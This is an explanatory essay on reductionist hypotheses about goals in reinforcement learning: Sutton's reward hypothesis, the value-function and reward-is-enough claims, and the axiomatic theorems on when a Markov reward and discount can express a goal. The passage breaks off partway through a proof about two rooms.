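# Reductionist hypotheses about goals in intelligent agents, and what reducing purpose to one number gains and loses

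## What does it mean to reduce a goal to one number?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a single number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the field's founders, believes that all goals and purposes can be expressed this way, a view called the reward hypothesis. He has also claimed that all efficient methods of making a series of decisions depend on predictions of future reward, and in 2021 he and three co-authors proposed that the pursuit of reward could account for intelligence.

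These claims are reductionist because they explain something varied in terms of something uniform. They have also been influential. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the modern field. Because all of Sutton's claims involve reward, readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another, and they need a little theory to keep the claims separate.

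### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent chooses actions, and the environment returns observations. The environment is everything the agent has to deal with. For a program that plays backgammon, it is the board, the dice and the opponent. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent might meet. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lets both the policy and the environment depend on the whole history, so something that happened long ago can affect the next observation.

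Most of the field works with a simpler model, the Markov decision process. In this model, the environment's current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history. Backgammon fits this model well because a player who can see the board and the dice does not need to know the earlier moves. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, stress that an action affects both the immediate reward and later situations, and through those situations, future rewards. The agent therefore has to weigh immediate reward against later reward.

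A reward scores what happened without showing the agent what it should have done. In *What is AI?*, a 2021 AIhub interview, the psychologist Stephen José Hanson asked Sutton whether a furnace under a thermostat might count as maximising reward. Sutton thought the two cases were similar in that both involve acting on the world, but nearly opposite in another way, because a heating controller has its instructions and drives an error to zero, while a reward maximiser "has to figure out what to do".

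The quantity that the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards from some moment on. Usually the sum gives less weight to later rewards. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, the discounted return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

where $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the kind of return that researchers study most. He excludes a $\gamma$ of exactly 1, which could make an endless sum infinite. At a $\gamma$ of 0 the agent cares about the next reward and nothing after it.

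Suppose an agent can have 2 points now or 3 points one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent should wait. At 0.5, it is worth 1.5, so the agent should take the 2 points. The two options tie when $\gamma$ is two thirds. The rewards are the same in both cases but the right choice is different, so the discount factor is part of the goal. Tuning it as a technical setting, to make learning run smoothly, also changes the goal.

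The discount $\gamma$ can also change from step to step. Bowling and colleagues let it depend on the latest observation and action, and weight each reward by the product of all the discounts before it. If every discount is 1, the rewards are simply added up. A constant discount below 1 gives the formula above. A discount of 0 at the end of a game removes all later rewards from the sum, so each game counts by itself. In this general sense, reducing a goal to reward means specifying both a reward and a discount.

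An agent learns its return too late to use it in choosing an action, so it needs an estimate in advance. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows that policy. A value function gives this number for every state, or for every pair of a state and an action. Sutton explained the idea to Hanson with chess, where every reward is zero until the game ends. During the game a player still has a sense of doing better or worse, and that sense is a value function because it predicts the final reward.

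*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton's 2015 tutorial, gives an example with two states, A and B, and two actions in each. In A, action 1 earns 10 points and leaves the agent in A. Action 2 loses 10 points but takes the agent to B four times in five. In B, action 1 earns 40 points and action 2 earns 20, and either action returns the agent to A four times in five. With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9 and optimal play afterwards, action 1 in A has a value of 130.39 and action 2 has a value of 133.77, so the agent should accept the immediate loss. An agent that considered only the next reward would stay in A forever, earning 10 points a step. If $\gamma$ is lowered to 0.5, staying in A becomes the better policy, because action 1 is then worth 20 points and action 2 is worth 13.33.

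### The three claims and their origins

Sutton's reward hypothesis is about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". It holds that these "can be well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number. According to Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton postulated it in 2004. Bowling and colleagues also attribute the hypothesis to Sutton, but they cite the computer scientist Michael Littman (2017) for it alongside Sutton's own texts, and the slides for their conference talk put both names under the quotation.

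In the reward hypothesis, "expected value" means an average over chance, so two gambles with the same average return count as equally good, even if the outcomes of one vary far more. "Cumulative sum" means that the goodness of a long stretch of time is added up from the goodness of its steps. "Well thought of" is the loosest phrase, and Bowling and colleagues interpret it strictly to mean that for any goal there must be a reward and a discount that rank policies exactly as the goal does. This is possible only if the goal meets certain consistency conditions.

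Sutton's later versions are shorter and not quite equivalent. He spoke to Hanson of "maximising a single scalar signal that we receive from the world", without mentioning expected values. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) wrote that goals are "well formulated as maximizing an externally received number (reward)", which is closer to advice on how to write goals down than to a claim about what goals are.

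Other people's paraphrases can instead make the hypothesis stronger. The Varsity's *Can artificial intelligence replicate human decision making* (2023), a student newspaper's report of a conference session with Sutton in Toronto, says the hypothesis means that the desire to maximise reward "drives all our goals and purposes". This is a much stronger claim because it is psychological. I could describe a bee's foraging as maximising some quantity without supposing that the bee desires that quantity.

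The value function hypothesis is about method. Sutton stated it most clearly in *Creating Human-level AI*, a talk he gave in Puerto Rico in January 2015. He claimed that when a problem takes several decisions, every efficient method has to "learn (or compute) value functions as an intermediate step". The words in parentheses widen the claim to include programs that already know how their environment works, which can compute values by planning instead of learning them from experience. According to The Varsity, Sutton repeated the claim at the Toronto session in June 2023 and added that moral decisions are all hedonism, which value functions turn into "hedonism with foresight".

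Sutton has not always made this claim so strongly. In *RL FAQ*, Sutton (2010) wrote only that the agent "may estimate a value function" and use it to improve its policy. In the Stanford abstract, the value function is one of four learned parts that an intelligent agent requires, along with perception, a policy for quick reactions, and a model of how one state leads to another. The 2015 slide also leaves "efficient" undefined. If an efficient method is defined as one that uses value functions, the hypothesis is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

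*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This reward-is-enough hypothesis uses a single goal to explain how agents could come to behave intelligently in so many different ways. The alternative is that each ability comes from a goal of its own. Researchers have tied perception to the task of picking out objects in an image, and language to several tasks, such as parsing and sentiment analysis. For social intelligence, they have used the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party can gain by changing its strategy alone.

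"Reward is enough" hypothesises that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It also hypothesises that the pursuit of reward "is enough to drive behaviour" that shows most, and perhaps all, of the abilities researchers study in animals and machines. Someone could accept the first claim without the second, just as one might understand the heart as serving survival without thinking that a wish to survive is enough to produce a heart. The second claim is about causes, so it needs evidence that these abilities do appear when an agent maximises reward.

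### How one claim can hold while another fails

Sutton reduces something different in each hypothesis. The reward hypothesis is about how to state a goal, the value function hypothesis is about how to pursue it, and the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about where the abilities needed to pursue it come from. Golf shows how different a goal can be from the method of pursuing it.

Sutton's 2015 tutorial reproduces a textbook example about playing one hole of golf. The player receives a reward of −1 for every stroke until the ball is in the hole. The state is the ball's position, and its value is the negative of the number of strokes remaining. For a player who uses only a putter, the value is −1 anywhere on the green, −2 in the band of grass from which one putt reaches the green, and so on back to the tee, where it is −6. The reward expresses the goal, and the value function is useful because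 a player who knows the value of each landing place knows which shot to try.

A single golf swing is over before the player can use any feedback. Sutton discussed this case in his FAQ when comparing reinforcement learning with evolutionary methods, which try out whole policies and keep those that score best. He wrote that attending to the state during the swing brings little or no benefit, so he would not expect reinforcement learning to have an advantage, and methods that insist on treating each sensation as a new state "may well do worse". The goal of the swing is still easy to express as a number, such as the distance between the ball and the hole, so the reward hypothesis holds even though value estimates don't help the player.

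A defender of the value function hypothesis could answer that a swing which allows no correction is a single decision, and that Sutton's claim was about multi-step problems. I think this answer succeeds, but it restricts the hypothesis to problems in which the agent learns something useful between decisions.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose a hospital manager keeps one score for patients' health and another for their dignity, and refuses to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. A single reward would misstate the manager's goal, because it would impose an exchange rate that the manager rejects. But the manager could predict both scores for every plan under consideration, and would then be using two value functions.

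Chess shows the difference between the reward hypothesis and the reward-is-enough hypothesis. A chess program's goal can be stated completely as winning. Sutton told Hanson that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started with only the reward for winning and developed subtle concepts such as the control of one side of the board. It did not learn language, which it does not need to play chess. A correct reward therefore does not guarantee broad abilities. This does not refute the 2021 paper, whose argument depends on environments much richer than a chessboard.

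Hanson raised the related worry that the paper should have explained how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton replied that it could not, because it was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." In his view, an agent needs a model to get reward, and reward drives it to build one.

### Atoms and pleasures

Sutton uses the word "reductionist" himself. His Toronto talk was titled *Reward and Related Reductionist Hypotheses*, according to his own list of talks, which fishpoint reproduces in the Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. In the interview with Hanson, he volunteered that the idea of reward seems "kind of reductionist and almost demeaning", because it suggests that our lives are only about getting pleasure and pain as scalar signals. He thought people should take that reaction seriously. But he pointed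 out that physicists reduce things to atoms and we have got used to it, since a person can accept being a heap of atoms if the arrangement is special. Perhaps, he went on, we are just very complicated reward maximisers in a very complicated world, and "that reduction does not demean us".

"Reduce" has at least two meanings. When physicists reduce a table to atoms, they mean that the table consists of atoms. When computer scientists reduce one problem to another, they mean only that they can translate it, so that a solution to the new problem yields a solution to the old one. For example, a travel agent can translate the search for the cheapest trip to Rome into a shortest-path problem on a graph, but this doesn't mean that the trip consists of graph edges. The reward hypothesis says that goals "can be well thought of" as reward maximisation, which requires only translation. Sutton's remark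 that we may be reward maximisers is about what we consist of. To support it, he would have to identify the reward, as physicists can identify atoms, but he conceded to Hanson that "we don't know what our rewards are".

In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx sets out two requirements for whatever serves as reward in people. It should be simple enough to match the signals we are born with, since its job is to correct our learning, and it should be what we are ultimately trying to achieve. Signals like sweetness and pain meet the first requirement. But if they must also meet the second, science and love become mere means of getting or avoiding such signals, which is the demeaning picture Sutton was trying to dispel.

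One response is to deny that reward is pleasure. Taha reports this distinction from the Toronto session and illustrates it with an athlete who endures painful training for later achievement. The example does not really support the distinction, because the return and the value function already describe accepting pain now for a larger benefit later. In his 2015 slides, Sutton described reward as "like pleasure and pain" and used the same pattern, in which people do unpleasant things for greater pleasure in the future. Taha notes that Sutton and the other speaker, the philosopher Julia Haas, disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

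Another objection is that people have many goals. Sutton's answer was that money, a big car, a house and good relationships are all parts of getting reward. Someone who buys the fancy car may be unable to afford the nice house, and has to choose. On this view, the apparent choice between goals is a choice between strategies for one goal. He added that people are good at such trade-offs and make them all the time. People do make them, but choosing the house does not show that someone measured house and car on a common scale. Sutton was less confident about curiosity. He granted that we value understanding the world apart from any immediate benefit, and asked himself whether this makes reward multi-dimensional. His answer was "Maybe, but maybe not". He said he loves the simplicity of a single number and will keep it as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can.

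Sutton has another reason besides simplicity. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, which fishpoint also reproduces, he called the reward formulation of goals "widely used but rarely loved". Many researchers would prefer to state goals in terms of the world, such as reaching a destination or benefiting humanity. They settle for reward because it is part of the agent's own experience, available at every step without a person to interpret the situation. An agent can learn continuously from a reward signal, but it has no way to check its progress if it is only told to benefit humanity. Someone still has to make the reward correspond to that benefit.

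Hanson suspected that all this amounts to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained animals and people by stimuli, responses and rewards, and refused to discuss what went on inside them. Sutton rejected the charge in the interview and in his FAQ, arguing that reinforcement learning is about the algorithms inside the agent, including its models of the world. He wrote that it shares with behaviourism an origin in the study of animal learning and an emphasis on the boundary with the environment, where everything "comes down to the actions taken and the states perceived".

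### From a claim about goals to a research programme

A researcher could accept the reward hypothesis without changing how they work, because a way of describing goals does not oblige anyone to build anything. The hypothesis gains practical force when combined with a definition by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. In 1998 he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, so a crane is not more intelligent than its driver just because it can lift more.

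Bowling and colleagues combine the two statements. If intelligence is the computation that goes into achieving goals, and every goal amounts to maximising expected reward, then a general method of maximising expected reward would contain all the computation that intelligence requires. Solving reinforcement learning would therefore be sufficient for building AI. In a footnote, they suggest that solving it may also be necessary, because a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly.

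Much of the argument's strength comes from its definition of intelligence. Sutton acknowledged this when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Someone who thinks of intelligence as understanding, or as the ability to converse like a person, has no reason to accept the conclusion. Sutton explicitly rejects the second of these views in his Stanford abstract, where he wrote that intelligence is not the ability to mimic people.

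It also matters what "solving reinforcement learning" covers. Haas, in a guide for philosophers, distinguishes reinforcement learning as a problem, as a research programme, and as a set of algorithms. The argument from McCarthy's definition applies to the problem. A laboratory that evolved its agents, and never estimated a value, could accept every step of it. Nor does the argument promise that anyone can solve the problem in full. Sutton holds that the world is much bigger and more complex than any agent, whose computing resources are therefore never enough, and he treats intelligence as a matter of degree. (Cats, he assured Hanson, are really intelligent.)

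McCarthy's definition doesn't explain what a "goal" is, so it leaves open whether a thermostat has one. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, says that a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to understand its behaviour that way. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. So does whether it is intelligent, since Sutton's 2015 slides place intelligence "in the eyes of the beholder". This is less of a problem for engineers, who usually start with a goal in mind and want to know whether some reward would express it. That question has a mathematical answer once we define a goal precisely.

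## What must be true of a goal for a reward to capture it?

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking. They prove that some reward and discount reproduce the ranking exactly if and only if it meets five conditions, or axioms. The reward here can depend only on the agent's latest observation and action.

### Goals as rankings of histories

The starting point is a preference relation, a ranking of histories in which one can be better than another or tied with it. Because chance affects what happens, a policy usually leads to a gamble, meaning a set of possible histories with a probability for each, so the relation has to rank gambles too. The goal does not depend on the environment. A hiker's wish to reach a summit by sunrise is the same in Norway as in the Alps, and the mountains only determine which histories the hiker can bring about.

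Gambles also supply information that a plain ranking lacks. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, imagine someone who prefers x to y and y to z. We can't tell from this ranking whether the person would rather have y for certain or a coin flip between x and z, because we don't know how much better x is than y.

Getting from histories to policies takes one more assumption, since histories are finite and an agent may go on acting forever. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its gamble over histories is at least as good at every length beyond some point. A savings plan that leaves its owner poorer for ten years and richer at every later date is therefore better than spending everything now. Policies that differ only in situations that never arise lead to the same histories, so they tie.

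Some pairs of policies remain unranked. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has a running total that alternates between 1 and 0, so it forever overtakes and falls behind a policy that earns 0.5 once and then nothing. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the goal and the reward leave the same pairs unranked. But Abel, who proved the theorem with three coauthors, writes with Ho in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that this way of comparing policies is natural but "just one choice".

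### Four axioms and a utility

Four of the five axioms come from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of gambles and either prefer one or judge them equally good. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana has made such a comparison. But a graduate who can't say whether a life in medicine would be better than, worse than, or as good as a life in music has an incomplete ranking.

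Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out cycles of preference. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the usual argument for transitivity, the money pump. Suppose someone prefers a car to a boat, a boat to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a car, and will pay $10 for each improvement. Starting with the bicycle, they pay to swap it for the boat, then the boat for the car, then the car for the bicycle, and end up with the same bicycle and $30 less.

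Independence concerns gambles that share a possible outcome. For any third gamble C and any probability p above 0 and below 1, A is at least as good as B exactly when

$$pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$$

where the curved symbol means "is at least as good as". Bowling and colleagues use the example of two identical coins. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, however the coins are weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it landed on tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed on heads, the apple is better. People do break this axiom in experiments, and so do some goals that involve caution about risk.

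The continuity axiom requires a break-even point. Suppose a commuter would most like to arrive early, then on time, then late. The train always arrives on time, while a taxi arrives early or late depending on traffic. The commuter must find the two equally good at some probability of the taxi arriving early. Someone who refuses any risk of being late, however small, has no break-even point and violates the axiom.

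Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking meets these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ that always gives the better gamble the higher utility, where a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. To build one for the commuter, we can give arriving early a utility of 1 and arriving late a utility of 0. If the commuter's break-even probability is 0.7, arriving on time has a utility of 0.7. A taxi with an 80% chance of being early then has a utility of 0.8, so the commuter should take it. If the chance were only 60%, the train would be better.

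The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the ranking unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was hotter. Abel and Ho conclude that a utility or a reward has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents, so a reward of 7 means nothing until we know what ranking it belongs to. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning.

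### A reward that may need the whole history

These four axioms are already enough to produce a reward. Let $t$ be a step, consisting of one observation and one action, and let $h \cdot t$ be the history $h$ followed by that step. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for the step as the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

When we add up these rewards over a history, everything cancels except the utilities at the start and end. The undiscounted total therefore ranks histories exactly as the goal does. In this sense, the reward hypothesis holds for every goal that meets the four axioms.

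The reward for a step may depend on everything before it. Suppose a viewer gets a utility of 10 from watching a mystery film and 6 from watching a comedy. Watching the mystery and then the comedy has a total utility of 16, but watching the mystery twice has a total of only 11, because the second time the viewer already knows who did it. The reward for watching the mystery is then 10 the first time and 1 the second time. An agent that sees only the current film can't tell which reward applies.

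In general, the agent would need to remember its entire history to compute this reward, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it. The reward also does little to simplify the goal. If there are ten possible steps, there are ten billion ten-step histories, and the four axioms allow each one to have a utility unrelated to the others'.

### The fifth axiom

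Bowling and colleagues therefore looked for a condition under which the reward depends only on the latest step, which they call a Markov reward. They needed a way to talk about how much better one history is than another, using only preferences. If A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D, then

$$u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D), \quad \text{so} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}u(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(B) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(C)$$

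The second equation describes a person who is indifferent between two coin flips, one between A and D and the other between B and C, so a comparison of amounts can be restated as a preference about gambles. If the first difference is some multiple of the second, the same method works with unequal probabilities.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, applies this method to a step placed before a history. Write $t \cdot A$ for the step $t$ followed by A. For each step there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

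$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

where $p = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". In terms of utility, placing $t$ in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(t)$. This factor can vary from step to step, but for a given step it must be the same whatever comes later. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, both sides are coin flips, and the agent must not care which of the two histories the step delays, even if one is much better than the other.

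The formula for reward follows in a few lines. We can set the utility of the empty history to 0, because the zero point is arbitrary. Now let A be any history $h$ and let B be the empty history, so that $t \cdot B$ is just the step $t$ by itself. Taking the utility of both sides of the axiom and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t) \times 0 = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If we define the reward $r(t)$ as the utility of the step by itself, this becomes

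$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Applied again to each later step, the formula turns the utility of a history into a discounted return.

To check the axiom with numbers, suppose a step has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5, and that u(A) = 4 and u(B) = 2. The step followed by A then has a utility of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the step followed by B has 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The probabilities in the axiom are 2/3 and 1/3. The gamble on the left is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2, and the gamble on the right is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4, so both are worth about 2.67.

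The film viewer's preferences violate the axiom. At the start of the evening, the viewer prefers the mystery to the comedy by 4. After watching the mystery once, the viewer prefers the comedy to a second viewing of the mystery by 5. No discount from 0 to 1 can turn a difference of 4 into −5.

By the resulting Markov reward theorem, a ranking meets the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount represent it. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a point to every reward can change it, because longer histories collect more of the extra points. The goal also determines the discount, so a person's preferences determine whether a task consists of separate games or continues forever with later rewards counting for less.

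Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers both functions from preferences. It uses break-even probabilities, as in the case of the commuter, to find the utility of taking each step once and of taking it twice in a row. If doing something once is worth 1 and doing it twice is worth 1.5, the reward is 1 and the discount is 1.5/1 − 1 = 0.5. The number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. But the formula divides by the reward, so it fails for any step whose reward is 0, which in chess is every move before the last. To find the discount for those steps, one would have to follow the step with something of known value.

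### One number or two

Because the theorem needs a discount as well as a reward, the phrase "a single number" understates what it takes to express a goal.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that a fixed discount isn't enough. In Pitis's example, a walker moves forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can drop to a lower path but never climb back. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The other utilities that matter are those of descending to the low path, either immediately or after one more step:

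| Starting path | Descend immediately | Take one more step first |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80 | 70 |
| High | 70 | 60 |

With a fixed discount γ, the reward for a step must be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so staying on the middle path forever must be worth more than staying on the high path forever. The walker ranks them the other way. Letting the discount differ between the paths solves the problem. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. If a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, staying there forever is worth 0. These numbers also fit the table.

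Pitis counts the walker as rational by a standard that adds three axioms to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The agent must rank policies equally if they lead to identical behaviour from a given state, and what happens must stop mattering if it is far enough in the future. The third axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that a preference between two plans that begin with the same action stay the same once the agent has taken that action. People are often inconsistent over time. Bowling and colleagues describe someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives.

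A fixed discount may still be good enough for someone who cares only about the best policy. Pitis proved that, for any discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives every action its true utility, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards. On the cliff, with a discount of 0.9, a walker who follows this reward correctly goes down to the low path. But under the same reward, staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, so a walker who had to choose between those two would choose wrongly. This matters in practice because an agent with a complicated goal may never find the best policy and will have to choose among worse ones.

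Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar formula by adding only one axiom to the four. Their memorylessness axiom requires that A is at least as good as B exactly when $t \cdot A$ is at least as good as $t \cdot B$, so the past can't change which future is better. The resulting formula gives each step a reward and a "reward multiplier", which can be any positive number, so a goal takes "two numbers per transition".

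The multiplier allows rankings that no plain sum of rewards could give, such as this ranking of lunches and concerts. A heavy lunch gives 2 points of pleasure and a sandwich gives 1, but the heavy lunch makes the eater so sleepy that everything afterwards counts a tenth as much. A good concert gives 10 points and a mediocre one 5. Alone, the heavy lunch is better than the sandwich, and the good concert is better than the mediocre one after either lunch. But the heavy lunch and the good concert together give 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the sandwich and the mediocre concert give 1 + 5 = 6.

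Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, called additivity, to get a plain sum in which every multiplier is 1. It implies that an agent can improve each part of a history without regard to the other parts. A still stronger axiom makes only the starting and final states matter. The utility of a history is then the difference between two numbers, one for each of those states. This suits chess and tennis, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where judges score the performance itself.

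Temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness differ in extreme cases. When the discount is 0, as at the end of a game, all futures tie, which temporal γ-indifference allows and memorylessness forbids. Bowling and colleagues state that the two conditions are equivalent if the discount can be any number from 0 upwards, but their proof assumes that it is above 0. Their main theorem excludes discounts above 1, which memorylessness allows. A discount could be above 1 if, for example, learning Italian before a holiday in Rome made every part of the holiday count for more.

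Pitis defends multipliers above 1. Suppose a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2, but half the time the walker trips and slides to the middle path, where the best plan is worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U is 182.5. The total would be infinite only if the walker never tripped, which has probability zero. Economists who limit the multiplier to 1 argue from the case where the same step repeats forever. Pitis replies that a rational agent doesn't have to rank histories that can't occur, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move again and again. Bowling and colleagues do require such rankings, because they define goals without reference to an environment, so the goals cover every sequence of observations and actions.

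### When the goal belongs to a designer

So far the agent has pursued its own goal and could work out the reward from its own observations, but engineers usually want an agent to pursue someone else's goal. Bowling and colleagues call an agent's own goals subjective and a designer's goals objective, where "objective" means only that the goal comes from outside the agent.

The designer has a separate stream of observations, which may contain more than the agent's. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot can see the whole flat, while the robot's camera shows one patch of floor. The theorem applies to the owner's ranking of their own histories. If that ranking meets the axioms, there is a reward that depends only on the owner's latest observation. The robot may be unable to compute this reward, so the owner has to send it.

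Adding a record of past events to each observation also lets a designer express some goals that would otherwise break temporal γ-indifference, provided the designer knows what to record. If each observation lists the films already seen, the first and second viewings of the mystery are different steps and can have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues expect this to work whenever a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal states, can keep the necessary record. They suggest a weaker version of the axiom for such cases, which would apply only to histories consistent with the record.

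The designer could send the reward and the discount separately. Bowling and colleagues instead multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it, so the agent still receives one number, as usual. In the lunch example, the designer would send 10 for the good concert after a sandwich and 1 for the same concert after a heavy lunch. To do this, the designer needs both functions and a running product of the discounts. Because the number sent also depends on earlier steps, this arrangement loses the property that the fifth axiom was meant to secure.

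### Has the theorem settled the hypothesis?

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" and uses the axioms to distinguish reward maximisation from the open-ended process of evolution. But Bowling and colleagues specify what it takes for the hypothesis to be true, and say that their account neither affirms nor refutes it.

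There is little room to doubt the deduction. The revised version of their paper comes with a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Li separately formalised the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in the same language. But a proof checker can establish only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. It cannot establish that all goals satisfy them, and Sutton's hypothesis about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is now equivalent to that claim, given the authors' reading of its terms.

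In 2024, Abel and colleagues argued that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. The completeness axiom, for instance, rules out values that a person can't compare. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that any objective a reward can't express must break an axiom, so what matters is whether any reasonable objectives do.

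Evidence about human behaviour can't easily answer that question. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices regularly depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of whoever pursues it, and that their theorem presumes goals that people can express rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, since someone can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. But it makes the reward hypothesis a claim about how goals ought to be, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that every reasonable goal is complete or respects independence.

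Temporal γ-indifference is harder to defend as a standard of rationality. A person with cyclical preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each seemed worthwhile. The film viewer who wants a comedy after the mystery makes no such mistake, and a reward can capture that preference once the observations include a list of the films already watched. Whether a goal meets this axiom therefore depends partly on how much of the past a single observation contains. For goals that depend on the past, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about it to the state.

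## Which goals can no simple reward capture?

Designers can't always add information to the state, because the states often come with the problem, like the squares of a board. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which goals a Markov reward can express when the states are fixed, and found that it can't express some very simple ones.

### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

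In one thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who does whatever earns the most reward. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob, but she can influence him only by writing a reward function. The environment is finite and includes the discount factor. Bob's policies are deterministic, so each one always selects the same action in a given state.

Alice might think of her task in any of three ways. She might accept some policies and reject all the others. She might order policies, with some great, some good and some to avoid. Or she might order trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. She could then ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

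Abel and colleagues proved that each of these kinds of task includes at least one task, in some environment, that no Markov reward expresses. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, a task with four acceptable policies. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its current square.

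The theorem doesn't mean that every environment contains such a task. In an environment with only one state, Alice can give 1 point for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest. Abel and Ho's informal restatement, that any finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express, is therefore too strong.

### A proof with two rooms

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms on a timetable that its actions don't affect. In each room it turns on either a red light or a blue light, and its owner wants the same colour in both rooms. A policy picks one colour for each room, so there are four policies. Red–red and blue–blue are good, while red–blue and blue–red are bad.

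Every policy visits each room equally often. Let $d_1$ be the expected number of visits to the first room, with each visit multiplied by the discount for the step at which it happens, and let $d_2$ be the same for the second room. If $r_1(x)$ is the reward for colour $x$ in the first room and $r_2(y)$ is the reward for colour $y$ in the second, the value of a policy at the start is

$$V(x,y) = d_1 r_1(x) + d_2 r_2(y)$$

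There is one term for each room. Adding up the values of the two good policies gives

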